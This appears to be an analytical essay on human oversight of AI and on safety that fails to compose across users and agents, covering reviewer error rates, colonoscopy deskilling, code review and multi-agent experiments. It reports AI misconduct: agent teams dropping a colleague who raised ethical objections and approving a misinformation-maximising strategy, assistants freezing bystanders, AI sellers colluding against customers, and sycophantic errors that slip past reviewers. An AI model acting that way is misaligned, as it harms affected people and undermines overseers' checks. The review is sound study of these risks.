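The rate of uncaught errors is the AI's error rate multiplied by the share of its errors that the reviewer misses. If an AI is wrong in 5 percent of cases and the reviewer misses 20 percent of those errors, 1 percent of cases end in an uncaught error. If a better AI is wrong in only 2 percent of cases, but the reviewer has come to trust it and misses 70 percent of its errors, uncaught errors rise to 1.4 percent of cases even though the AI is more accurate.

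| AI's error rate | Share the reviewer misses | Uncaught errors |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 1.0% |
| 2% | 20% | 0.4% |
| 2% | 50% | 1.0% |
| 2% | 70% | 1.4% |
| 0.9% | 100% | 0.9% |

The pair gets worse only if the share of errors the human misses grows by a larger factor than the AI's error rate falls. In this invented example, the error rate fell by a factor of 2.5, so the share missed would have to rise from 20 percent to over 50 percent.

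Some of this rise could happen without any change in the reviewer. In 100 cases, for example, the first AI might make five errors, of which the reviewer catches four. If the new AI avoids three of those four, two errors remain, and she catches one of them. She now misses half of the errors instead of a fifth, though she is as careful as before and the pair still lets only one error through. For the pair to get worse, she must start to miss errors she would once have caught, or the new AI must make errors that are harder to spot, perhaps because it words them to suit what she already believes, as a sycophantic assistant does. The tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking is called *automation bias*.

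The harm from over-reliance is also limited, because a reviewer can at worst miss every error. In this example, an AI that is wrong in fewer than 1 percent of cases does better without review than the original pair did, so a better AI can make the pair worse only if its error rate is between 1 and 5 percent. However, the formula counts all errors as equally bad, and it gives a rate, not a total. If the AI also doubles the amount of work, the same error rate produces twice as many uncaught errors.

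Checking less is sometimes the right decision. Suppose a check costs £1 and catches 80 percent of errors, and an uncaught error costs £50. With the first AI, a check saves £2 on average (0.05 × 0.8 × £50), so it is worth making. With the second, it saves only 80 pence, so a sensible firm stops checking. Uncaught errors then rise from 1 to 2 percent, but the average cost per case, including checks, falls from £1.50 to £1. The firm has decided well if it bears the £50 itself and hasn't overlooked a rare error that would cost millions. If its customers bear most of the loss, stopping the checks may cost them more than it saves the firm.

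### What experiments on human–AI pairs found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Most of them used older kinds of AI than today's chatbots. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together. To compare different tasks, the paper reports the differences in performance as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly a number of standard deviations.

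On average, people with an AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). The losses came from decision tasks, in which people chose from a fixed set of options (*g* = −0.27). Tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, showed a gain of 0.19, but this was based on only 34 results and could be due to chance.

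The result depended more on whether the people or the AI were better at the task to begin with. When people were better, the pair outperformed both the people alone and the AI alone (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). One of the pooled experiments used the same set-up for different tasks, with an AI that was 73 percent accurate on each. People who classified pictures of birds were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI. People who tried to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI, which was still below the AI's own 73 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

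Missed errors alone can't explain the result for hotel reviews. A reviewer who approved everything would leave the pair exactly as accurate as the AI. To do worse, people must overrule the AI when it is right more often than they correct it when it is wrong. The formula for the pair's total error rate therefore needs a second term:

*total errors = e × m + (1 − e) × f*

Here *e* is the AI's error rate, *m* is the share of its errors that the reviewer misses, and *f* is the share of its correct answers that she spoils. If the AI has an error rate of 2 percent, and the reviewer misses 70 percent of its errors and spoils 1 percent of its correct answers, the total error rate is about 2.4 percent, which is worse than having no reviewer. Telling the reviewer to be more suspicious of the AI may lower *m* and raise *f*. Because correct answers are so much more common than errors, even a small rise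 in *f* can cancel the benefit.

These results don't show that a pair gets worse as its AI improves. When the AI was better than the people, they still gained more than average from working with it instead of alone (*g* = 0.74). The pairs did worse only in comparison with the AI working alone. To test the example with the 5 percent and 2 percent AIs, researchers would have to give comparable people the same task with a weaker and a stronger AI and count the errors that got through.

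Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI and found the same general pattern. They used 1,955 results from 420 papers, with almost no overlap with the earlier set. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35). This isn't evidence that pairs have got worse since the 2024 analysis, which found −0.23 for the second comparison, because the margins of error overlap and the tasks were different. Pairs did better when people and AI handled separate parts of the task. Explanations from the AI also went with larger gains over people working alone, though they had made no significant difference in the earlier analysis. The researchers caution that such patterns do not establish causes.

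The 2026 analysis has two weaknesses. Only 171 of its results come from experiments that also tested the AI alone, which is the comparison needed to tell whether a human adds anything. And AI agents did nearly all the work of finding the papers, reading them and extracting the numbers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage and describe this as a sanity check, not a formal test of reliability. That is a light human check, but the agreement with the earlier, manual analysis is reassuring.

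### Loss of skill among doctors

Experiments usually last about an hour, but people in a job work with the same AI for months and may lose the skill they need to check it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor moves a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software marks suspicious spots on the screen, but the doctor still has to find any adenomas the software misses.

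*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before and in 22.4 percent of 648 patients after. The drop remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex.

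A possible reason is that doctors who get used to the software wait for its marks and search less actively themselves. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when they used the software.

But the study had no comparison group of doctors without the software, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the drop. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take patients from their waiting lists, and they carried out 1,382 colonoscopies after the software was introduced, up from 795 before. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, and the doctors may have been in more of a hurry. The study did not record how long they spent inspecting the bowel, which Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers an important omission because inspection time can strongly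 affect what a doctor finds. Detection rates fell most at the two centres where they had been highest, which could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good period. The number of advanced adenomas found per patient did not change.

On the days with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, more than on the AI-free days but less than the 28.4 percent before the software arrived. After the researchers adjusted for other factors, the drop from 28.4 percent could be due to chance. If it is real, it would mean that earlier trials overstated the software's benefit, because they compared doctors using it with doctors whose unaided performance it had already weakened. Zhou thinks this is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial had used the software before.

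A later trial in Norway found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
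|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither they nor the experienced doctors did significantly better or worse than at the start. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times what they had been at the start, with a margin of error from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish study had estimated 0.69. The Norwegian trial makes a loss of that size look unlikely, but a smaller loss is still possible.

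Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once the software is gone. That would be better news for a hospital that stops using AI than for one whose AI fails for an afternoon. The trial also ran for years, so some doctors may have improved with practice. Several of the inexperienced doctors did few colonoscopies in the last phase.

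Evidence from other parts of medicine is scarce. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. Some evidence points the other way. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that doctors who trained with the software did better colonoscopies later, though they studied only six doctors.

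van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) also distinguish losing a skill from trusting a machine too much, in a letter about the Polish study published under the same title. Automation bias occurs when a doctor accepts a wrong suggestion in the moment. In what they call "skill reallocation", she gradually practises one part of her job less because a tool does it reliably, and pays more attention to other parts. They see no harm in this as long as the hospital preserves the skills that people need when the tool is absent or wrong. The Polish researchers replied that their study had produced hypotheses that still need proper trials.

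Neither study measured the share of the AI's errors that doctors miss, which is the quantity used in the formula. A doctor who finds less without the software will probably also find less of what the software overlooks, but nobody has shown how much less.

### More code than people can read

In software, the human check is called code review. A programmer proposes a change, called a pull request, and a colleague examines it before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that AI should double the number of merged (accepted) pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, pull requests per active developer had risen from 21 to 44 a month, and the company labelled about 90 percent of them as written by AI.

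The number of pull requests more than tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share in which a human wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent. Meanwhile, the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. On these figures, the number of changes that no human reviewed grew roughly ninefold.

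Yet quality did not visibly collapse. The merge rate hardly changed, and developers undid no larger a share of changes than before. He and colleagues warn against reading much into the merge rate, since more lenient reviewers also approve more changes. The revert rate, the share of changes later undone, is more informative because bad code that a reviewer misses often has to be removed. But it doesn't capture defects that nobody has noticed yet or code that will be hard to maintain.

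So the study shows that people checked less, but not that more errors got through. The AI's error rate may have fallen enough to offset the reduced human review, or the automated reviewers may have caught what people no longer looked for. The damage may also take longer to appear than the study lasted. The revert rate is not enough to tell these explanations apart, because it depends on the error rate multiplied by the share of errors missed.

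Reviewers still checked AI's work. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same developer in the same month. Those labelled as AI-written were as likely as others to get a human review, drew about 9 percent more human comments, and took about 20 percent longer to go from first review to merging. This looks more like a shortage of time that affected all code than like automation bias.

Evidence from other projects is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. The share of pull requests that people reviewed was typically about 8 percentage points lower for AI-assisted pull requests than for others. Weighting the results by contributor removed this gap, which suggests that it came from particular people rather than from AI code in general. Review was much rarer for "fleet operators",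 presumably developers who run many AI agents at once. In one version of the analysis, the review rate fell from about 50 percent in early 2024 to below 30 percent, though it fell less in projects that were active throughout.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests made by a human with an AI were closed without any explicit review. It also found that those from people with little stake in the code got less scrutiny than those from core members, the reverse of the usual pattern. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that pull requests from four of five AI coding agents received more comments on average than human ones. Comment counts can overstate human attention, though, since bots wrote about half the comments at the company that He and colleagues studied.

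### Does safety make the eventual failure worse?

The harm from a missed error depends on what the AI was in charge of. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* that making AI safer could make its eventual failure more destructive. They compare AI to a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher before she falls. It would be wrong to give it to her, because a fall from four feet would break a few bones, while a fall from higher up could kill her.

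The argument has four premises:

1. A safety failure will occur. (Cappelen and colleagues suggest counting an event as a failure if it directly kills at least 10,000 people.)
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures raise the power that AI can be expected to have when it first fails.
4. We should not do what we expect to make things worse.

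It follows that we should not make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle because the conclusion is highly implausible but the reasoning seems sound, and they find it surprisingly hard to answer. They do not object to ordinary precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments, because sterilising does not make the instruments more dangerous over time.

Their argument is about power, but trust could have a similar effect. If an AI makes few visible mistakes, people may give it more important work and check it less, so its first serious failure does more damage even if it is no more capable than before. The evidence from code review only partly fits this. People did hand over more of the checking, but mainly because they had too much to read, not because anyone had shown the AI was safe.

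If failure is certain, safety measures can only change how bad it will be. If it isn't, we have to multiply the chance of failure by the damage, much as we multiply the AI's error rate by the share of errors people miss. Suppose that without a safety measure, AI is certain to fail and kill 100,000 people. With the measure, it becomes powerful enough to kill 300,000, but the chance of failure is only 20 percent. Expected deaths fall from 100,000 to 60,000. The measure would do more harm than good only if the chance of failure stayed above a third.

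Cappelen and colleagues anticipate that optimists will deny the first premise, and offer three reasons for doubting that safety can keep up with danger:

- **Bottlenecks.** Safety always depends on fallible people and devices, such as regulators, programmers and off-switches, and there is a limit to how reliable these can become.
- **The perfection barrier.** It gets harder and harder to remove the last remaining risks, just as it gets harder to hit ever smaller parts of a bullseye, whereas causing damage takes no precision at all.
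- **Fluctuation.** Even if AI helps with safety as much as it adds to the danger, the balance will sometimes tip the wrong way, and the later this happens, the more powerful the AI will be.

These are good reasons to think that safety will never be perfect. But imperfect safety makes failure certain only if people cannot reduce the yearly risk fast enough. People can also stop making AI more powerful at some point, or stop giving it more responsibility. A later failure would then be no worse than an earlier one, so safety measures that postpone failure would help without making it worse. Cappelen and colleagues mention that people might choose not to build extremely powerful AI, but leave this possibility for further work.

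Postponing a failure may be worthwhile even if the failure is inevitable, just as a doctor does something worthwhile by giving a patient thirty more years of life. Cappelen and colleagues consider a related reply, that the benefits of AI before a disaster could outweigh the disaster itself. They call this a gamble because a powerful AI could also do great harm before then. Their objection is fair if the disaster is human extinction, but it is less convincing for smaller disasters. Cappelen and colleagues themselves accept that benefits can outweigh disasters in the case of aircraft, where maintenance checklists may have led to larger planes and deadlier crashes, but most people think air travel is worth it.

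Another reply is that safety measures shouldn't be judged by the size of the first failure. In an example from Cappelen and colleagues, a terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack much bigger, but is obviously right. Cappelen and colleagues agree, but reply that AI is less clear-cut. Losing the village might have led the town to protect itself, and an AI that seems safe might attract money that makes the disaster happen sooner. They concede that the overall effect of safety measures then has to be judged case by case, so they have not given a general argument against them.

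People could also try to limit the damage from a failure instead of preventing it. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that this can keep pace with a powerful AI, and add that it may spread out the possible dates of failure. If damage grows with the square of time, a failure in year 10 does 100 units of damage, while an even chance of failure in year 5 or year 15 does 125 on average, because the late failure adds more damage than the early one avoids. The arithmetic is right, but it leaves out the reduction in damage that the measure is meant to achieve. If the measure halves the damage whenever the failure comes, the average is 62.5.

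They make an exception for measures that both prevent a fall and soften it. Handles fixed to the rock make the climb easier, but the climber can also grab them if she falls, so she may be better off even though she climbs higher. Practice without the AI could work similarly for doctors, by helping them notice when the software is wrong and carry on if it has to be switched off.

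## When help that is safe for each user is unsafe for everyone

Suppose none of the problems described so far arises. Every AI gives its user correct information, doesn't change what the user wants and makes no errors that a reviewer would need to catch. Millions of people use these AIs while sharing the same roads, offices and job market. Whether the result is safe depends on whether safety for each user carries over to the whole group. Some properties of parts do carry over, as when red bricks make a red wall, but others don't, since light bricks can make a heavy wall.

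Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, express the failure of composition as a formula. Let *F*(π) mean that the behaviour π meets the specification, and let π<sub>1</sub> to π<sub>N</sub> be the behaviour of *N* separate agents. Composition fails when

*F*(π) ≠ *F*(π<sub>1</sub>) ∧ … ∧ *F*(π<sub>N</sub>)

where π is what the agents do together and ∧ means "and". The two sides can differ in either direction, so a whole can also be better than its parts. Altmann and colleagues trace the harmful cases to the way designers divide up a task. The designer has an overall aim but must give each agent a smaller one, based on what that agent can observe. Part of the aim can get lost in the division, even if every agent then does its own share perfectly. In one of their test environments, two agents learn separately to cross between two rooms through the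 same narrow gap, in opposite directions. Each agent's plan makes sense as long as the other isn't there.

Safety researchers came to a similar view by studying accidents. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have accidents however careful their operators are, because their parts interact in unexpected ways and problems spread before anyone can step in. The engineer Nancy Leveson argues that an accident can happen without any part breaking. Her examples include the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Investigators concluded that the legs had probably produced a brief signal as they unfolded, which was normal, and that the software, following its specification, had treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines too early. Leveson therefore treats safety as a property of the whole system, since even a perfectly reliable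 part can be unsafe in the wrong surroundings. She is more hopeful than Perrow because she thinks engineers can control how the parts interact.

### An honest route adviser

In 1968 the German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that adding a road to a network can make everyone's journey longer. In a common version of his example, 4,000 people drive from the same suburb to the same city every morning. They can go through town A or town B:

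- **Through A:** a narrow road that takes *T*/100 minutes when *T* drivers use it, then a wide road that always takes 45 minutes.
- **Through B:** a wide road that always takes 45 minutes, then a narrow road that takes *T*/100 minutes.

The drivers split evenly, so each journey takes 2,000/100 + 45 = 65 minutes, and nobody can save time by switching.

Now an AI route adviser discovers a short link from A to B that takes almost no time to drive. A driver who uses it can take both narrow roads and avoid both wide ones. The first driver to use it needs only 20 + 20 = 40 minutes. Even with all 4,000 drivers on it, a narrow road takes 40 minutes, which is still less than the 45 minutes a wide road takes. So the adviser can truthfully tell every driver that the link is the fastest way, whatever the others do. When they all follow this advice, each journey takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. Nobody goes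 back to an old route, because that would take 40 + 45 = 85 minutes.

The trip takes 65 minutes when no driver has the adviser and 80 when all of them do. In between, if *k* drivers have the adviser and the rest split evenly between the old routes, each narrow road carries 2,000 + *k*/2 drivers. Drivers with the adviser then need 40 + *k*/100 minutes, and the others need 65 + *k*/200.

| Drivers with the adviser | Their journey (minutes) | Other drivers' journey | Average |
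|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 65 | 65 |
| 500 | 45 | 67.5 | 64.7 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 70 | 65 |
| 2,000 | 60 | 75 | 67.5 |
| 3,000 | 70 | 80 | 72.5 |
| 4,000 | 80 | – | 80 |

Early users save time, partly by slowing everyone else down, which is an externality. Once more than 2,500 drivers use the adviser, even their journeys take longer than before it existed. But at every stage, users are still faster than other drivers, so a company that compared the two groups would find a benefit each time, even as the average journey kept getting longer.

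A trial in a smaller town could mislead the company too, because the link lengthens journeys only when more than 3,000 people drive. If only 2,000 people made the trip, the link would cut everyone's journey from 55 minutes to 40.

The example proves that advice can be true and chosen to serve each person who receives it, and still leave them all worse off. This can happen without a hidden aim, an error or a foolish user. The result was even predictable, since anyone who knew the travel times could have calculated the 80 minutes beforehand. Greater intelligence alone would not help either, because even if a brilliant adviser explained the whole problem to its driver, the driver would still do best to take the link.

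But the example doesn't show how often such situations occur, and a longer commute is not an unsafe outcome. The example also doesn't depend on AI, because a printed map would have the same effect if everybody bought one. At most, AI makes the problem more likely by giving good advice to more people more quickly.

The result also depends on whom the adviser serves. An adviser serving the drivers as a group would show the link to 500 of them each morning, in rotation, so each driver would use it once every eight days. On the other seven days, it would hide a 45-minute route from that driver, who would spend 67.5 minutes on the road. The driver could fairly complain, and might switch to a more forthcoming competitor. The rotation would save the average driver about 19 seconds a day compared with never mentioning the link. Closing the link would be simpler, but would require authority over the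 road.

### Help that takes options from someone else

The 4,000 drivers were all users, and they all lost equally, but often an AI helps one person in a place where others live or work too. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that keeps a manager's calendar in order by repeatedly reserving scarce meeting rooms, which makes it harder for the rest of the team to meet. This can happen even if the assistant has no goal of hindering the team and no information about the effect on them.

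They measure such effects with empowerment, which is roughly how much a person's actions affect what happens next. Formally, it is the mutual information between someone's next few actions and the state of the world afterwards. If I choose equally often among four doors and each leads to a different room, my choice carries two bits of information about where I end up. If all four doors lead to the same corridor, my choice carries none, even though I can still open any door.

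Yang and colleagues generated 400 worlds, each a 5-by-5 grid with walls and boxes. A simulated user and a simulated bystander walk towards goals, which reappear elsewhere once reached. An assistant moves boxes to help the user. The researchers trained it either to increase the user's empowerment or to work out the user's goal and help with that. Neither aim included the bystander. The table gives the share of worlds in which the bystander had less empowerment with the trained assistant than with one that acted at random.

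| What the assistant can do | Trained to increase the user's empowerment | Trained to serve the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In one world, the assistant pushed a box towards the bystander's goal, could not pull it back, and stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. The 96 percent figure came from assistants that could freeze the bystander for three steps at a time. The researchers suspect that these assistants treated the bystander's movements as a disturbance and learned to remove it by freezing the bystander. The other kind of assistant had less reason to freeze the bystander because its calculations already allowed for the bystander's random movements. Giving an assistant more abilities did not always increase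 the harm, which also depended heavily on the assistant's exact aim.

Yang and colleagues also prove that the bystander loses overall if the assistant helps the user at the bystander's expense so often that these losses exceed the bystander's gains from the assistant's other actions. The theorem does little more than add up gains and losses. It gives a condition to look for but doesn't show how common that condition is.

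The percentages depend on comparing the trained assistant with a random one. In one world, the bystander starts out trapped behind a box, and the trained assistant leaves the box there because moving it never helps the user. This counts as disempowerment because a random assistant would sometimes move the box by chance, even though the bystander would be just as trapped with no assistant. The simulated people also never change their behaviour, whereas a real bystander would complain to the owner of a robot that kept freezing them.

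An assistant that freezes other people has arguably misunderstood a user who cares about them. That is surely right for a nurse whose robot blocks a patient's way, but it is less convincing for the manager, who may be quite content with the meeting rooms. The researchers also tried an assistant that counted the bystander's empowerment equally with the user's. In 106 worlds where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. Someone has to decide how much the user should give up, and the user who pays for the assistant may disagree with the bystander about that.

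### When everyone relies on the same good adviser

People can also hinder each other by all taking the same good advice. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models this with two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with a more accurate algorithm. The two evaluators make their mistakes independently, but if both firms use the algorithm, they get the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available.

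Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, however accurate the humans are, there can be a more accurate algorithm that each firm does best to adopt, even though the two firms together would hire better people if neither adopted it. They call this a type of Braess's paradox. Their proof requires two conditions, and they show that common models of ranking errors satisfy both. First, when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice must on average be better than its second. Second, a firm that chooses second must do better if its rival used a less accurate ranking.

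Suppose, for example, that three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to a firm. The Mallows model, a standard model of ranking errors, multiplies a ranking's probability by a fixed factor for each pair of candidates in the wrong order. With a factor of 0.5, the humans put the best candidate first 57 percent of the time. The algorithm's factor is 0.46, so it does this 60 percent of the time. The table shows the average value of the person a firm hires.

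| | Rival uses a human | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm uses a human** | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| **Firm uses the algorithm** | 6.38 | 6.18 |

A firm does better with the algorithm whether or not its rival uses it. But when both use it, each gets 6.18, compared with 6.21 when neither does. The firm that chooses second has to take the algorithm's second choice, and if the algorithm has misjudged someone, both firms rely on the same misjudgement. An independent evaluator might have spotted a good candidate whom the first firm had missed.

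The loss in this example is only half a percent, and it occurs only if the algorithm ranks the best candidate first between about 59.3 and 60.5 percent of the time. The firms wouldn't both adopt a less accurate algorithm, and they would be better off if they both adopted a more accurate one. A small improvement in accuracy would therefore eliminate the loss here.

A later paper, *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026; the 2021 paper is by Jon Kleinberg), limits how large this loss can be for any number of firms and advisers. It proves that when no firm can gain by changing its adviser, the total value of the people hired is at least half of what the best possible choice of advisers would achieve.

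The proof compares the firms' actual choices with that best arrangement. Some of the candidates a firm would hire in the best arrangement have already gone to firms ahead of it in the queue. If these candidates account for at least half the value of the best arrangement, the firms already have that half. Otherwise, more than half the value lies in candidates who are still free when the firm that would hire them gets its turn. Each firm could then expect to get at least the value of its own share of these free candidates by switching to the adviser it has in the best arrangement. Since no firm gains by switching, the firms together must already be getting at least half the value of the best arrangement.

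Traffic has a comparable limit. Tardos and Tim Roughgarden proved in 2002 that, on roads where travel time rises linearly with the number of cars, drivers who each choose the fastest route take at most a third longer on average than they would under the best possible plan. In the route example, drivers take 80 minutes, which is 24 percent more than the best possible average of 64.7.

The guarantee for hiring depends on an adviser being more likely to rank any two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. This condition can fail if an adviser is systematically biased against some applicants. Kleinberg and colleagues show that without it there is no limit to the loss, but they prove weaker guarantees for milder violations.

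Half of the best possible result may be tolerable in hiring, but not when the result is measured in lives saved. These results also concern averages, and a shared adviser can do worse damage when it fails everywhere at once. Suppose ten banks each use an adviser that fails badly in one year out of a hundred. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten banks fail in the same year is about one in 10<sup>20</sup>. If they share one adviser, it is one in a hundred. The average number of failures is the same, but an economy can cope with one failed bank far more easily than with ten. Kleinberg and Raghavan mention this older worry about monoculture, along with the harm to individuals, since an applicant whom the shared algorithm scores poorly may be rejected by every employer. Simultaneous failure seems the more serious problem for safety, though their theorem shows that monoculture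 can do harm without it.

### Groups of AI agents

Every adviser in the models above is loyal and competent by assumption. Experiments with language models can't guarantee either trait, but they can show what happens when developers put several safety-trained agents together.

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared single agents with teams that used the same model. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, and they mainly tested its Claude models. In ten tasks, the AI acted as a consultancy writing a proposal for a client. They based these tasks on cases in which US authorities had taken action against companies, such as a bank that had increased its profits by discriminating between borrowers. In two other tasks, the AI wrote software either to recommend news articles or to decide which intensive-care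 patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers scored each result for business success and ethics. In the consultancy tasks, the ethics score measured how well a proposal followed Anthropic's published principles for Claude.

With Opus 4.1, teams did better than single agents on business goals but worse on ethics. In the consultancy tasks, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on ethics, on a scale from 1 to 7. They also refused more tasks, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score, but they still scored 2.27 points higher when refusals were excluded. Another AI assigned these scores, so the researchers also asked people to rate 74 proposals without knowing their source. On a scale from 0 to 1, the raters gave the single agents' proposals 0.72 on average and the teams' 0.38.

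The transcripts suggest two reasons. The first is the division of work. An agent that only had to prepare financial projections didn't consider what they were for, whereas a single agent always saw the whole problem. The second is how agents handled objections. When an agent raised an ethical concern by email, colleagues ignored it and then stopped including that agent in their messages. In one run of the news task, an agent devised a strategy that maximized misinformation and asked a colleague for approval. The colleague approved it, even though it had written a more balanced algorithm itself.

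An agent that has only the information in its spreadsheet may be doing its best, and lacking other information does not make it unaligned under Christiano's definition. An agent that drops a colleague for raising an objection seems less aligned to begin with. The teams were arguably *more* aligned with the client, who had asked for profit, and less aligned with the developer, much like the early version of GPT-4 that would help its user with anything.

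A newer model, Opus 4.5, did better. On a scale from 0 to 1, the teams' ethical deficit relative to single agents fell from 0.483 to 0.045 in the consultancy tasks and from 0.154 to 0.007 in the sepsis task. In the news task, both single agents and teams improved, but the deficit stayed at 0.142. Two OpenAI models showed no consistent difference between teams and single agents, in one case because the single agents already scored poorly. The results count against the idea that groups of AI agents inevitably behave worse than their members, but they also show that a developer can't assume good behaviour will carry over from single agents to teams. Shen and colleagues chose tasks in which profit and ethics conflict, and both Claude models date from 2025, so the gap can't be taken as typical of AI teams today.

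The order in which agents speak can change what a group decides. In *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 5,760 invented loan applications to four agents that used the same model, in the roles of regulator, data scientist, risk manager and consumer advocate. Each agent saw what the earlier ones had written, and the last one decided. With a small Llama model, the group approved between 36.4 and 95.4 percent of the applications, depending only on the order. With a much larger Llama model, the range was 71.5 to 93.2 percent. The group tended to approve fewer applications when the risk manager went first.

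The larger agents agreed with one another more than 99.9 percent of the time and almost never corrected an error. The early agents must have influenced the rest, rather than each agent reaching the same view independently, because the same agents reached different decisions when their order changed.

The researchers also had the four agents judge each application separately and a fifth agent combine their verdicts. This removed the effect of order, but the small model approved 98.3 percent of applications, including 95 percent of those with poor credit. It treated different groups of applicants almost equally because it rejected hardly anyone.

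Bajaj and colleagues conclude that the arrangement of the agents determines safety and that larger models make things worse. Their figures only partly support this. Larger models did correct fewer errors, but they reduced the effect of order from 59 percentage points to about 21, and in the separate arrangement the larger Llama model still distinguished good credit from bad. The researchers also gave the agents different priorities, so it isn't surprising that who spoke first mattered. And because they did not set out to define a correct lending rule, the swings show that the group was unreliable but don't establish that it was doing harm. It is still troubling that an applicant's loan could depend on a programmer's arbitrary choice.

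Großmann describes two similar studies. In one, by De Marzo and colleagues, agents that tended to conform could drive a whole population to the opposite of the position each would have taken alone. In the other, by Nakamura and colleagues, agents with a shared goal sometimes used private messages to plot towards conflicting goals, though they did not always act on these plots. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) adds that AI sellers can drift into colluding against customers without being told to, and argues for rules that govern whole populations of agents.

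Großmann concedes that none of the studies he cites establishes that its agents were perfectly aligned, so they can't show that perfectly aligned agents would form a harmful group. They do show that testing agents one at a time, after the training developers actually use, is not enough to predict what a group of them will do. That may be the more useful finding for anyone deciding whether to deploy such a group.

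### Stating what each part assumes

Großmann concludes that "alignment does not compose", which is a stronger claim than his evidence supports. Shen and colleagues say that it does not compose *by default*, which leaves room for designs in which it does.

Computer scientists have a method for this, called assume-guarantee reasoning, which they use to check programs too large to examine as a whole. Each part comes with a contract that says: if my surroundings satisfy condition *A*, I guarantee result *G*. The whole is safe if

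1. every part keeps its contract,
2. every assumption follows from what the other parts guarantee or from known facts about the environment, and
3. the guarantees together imply that the whole is safe.

A complication arises when two parts rely on each other, so that part 1 behaves well as long as part 2 does, and vice versa. This doesn't prove that either behaves well, because it would also be true if both misbehaved from the start. The usual solution is to show that both start correctly and that whenever one has kept its guarantee up to some step, the other keeps its own through at least the next step.

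The method works well on the route adviser. The average journey doesn't get longer if at most 1,000 drivers use the link, so a contract could limit the adviser to 1,000 users at a time. If a rival enters with the same limit, both can comply with their contracts and still send 2,000 drivers over the link, which raises the average to 67.5 minutes. Each contract depended on the assumption that there was no other adviser. Once somebody writes this assumption down, the advisers can share the limit. The Mars lander had the same kind of gap, because its software depended on only a landing triggering the signal, and nobody made sure that the legs met this condition.

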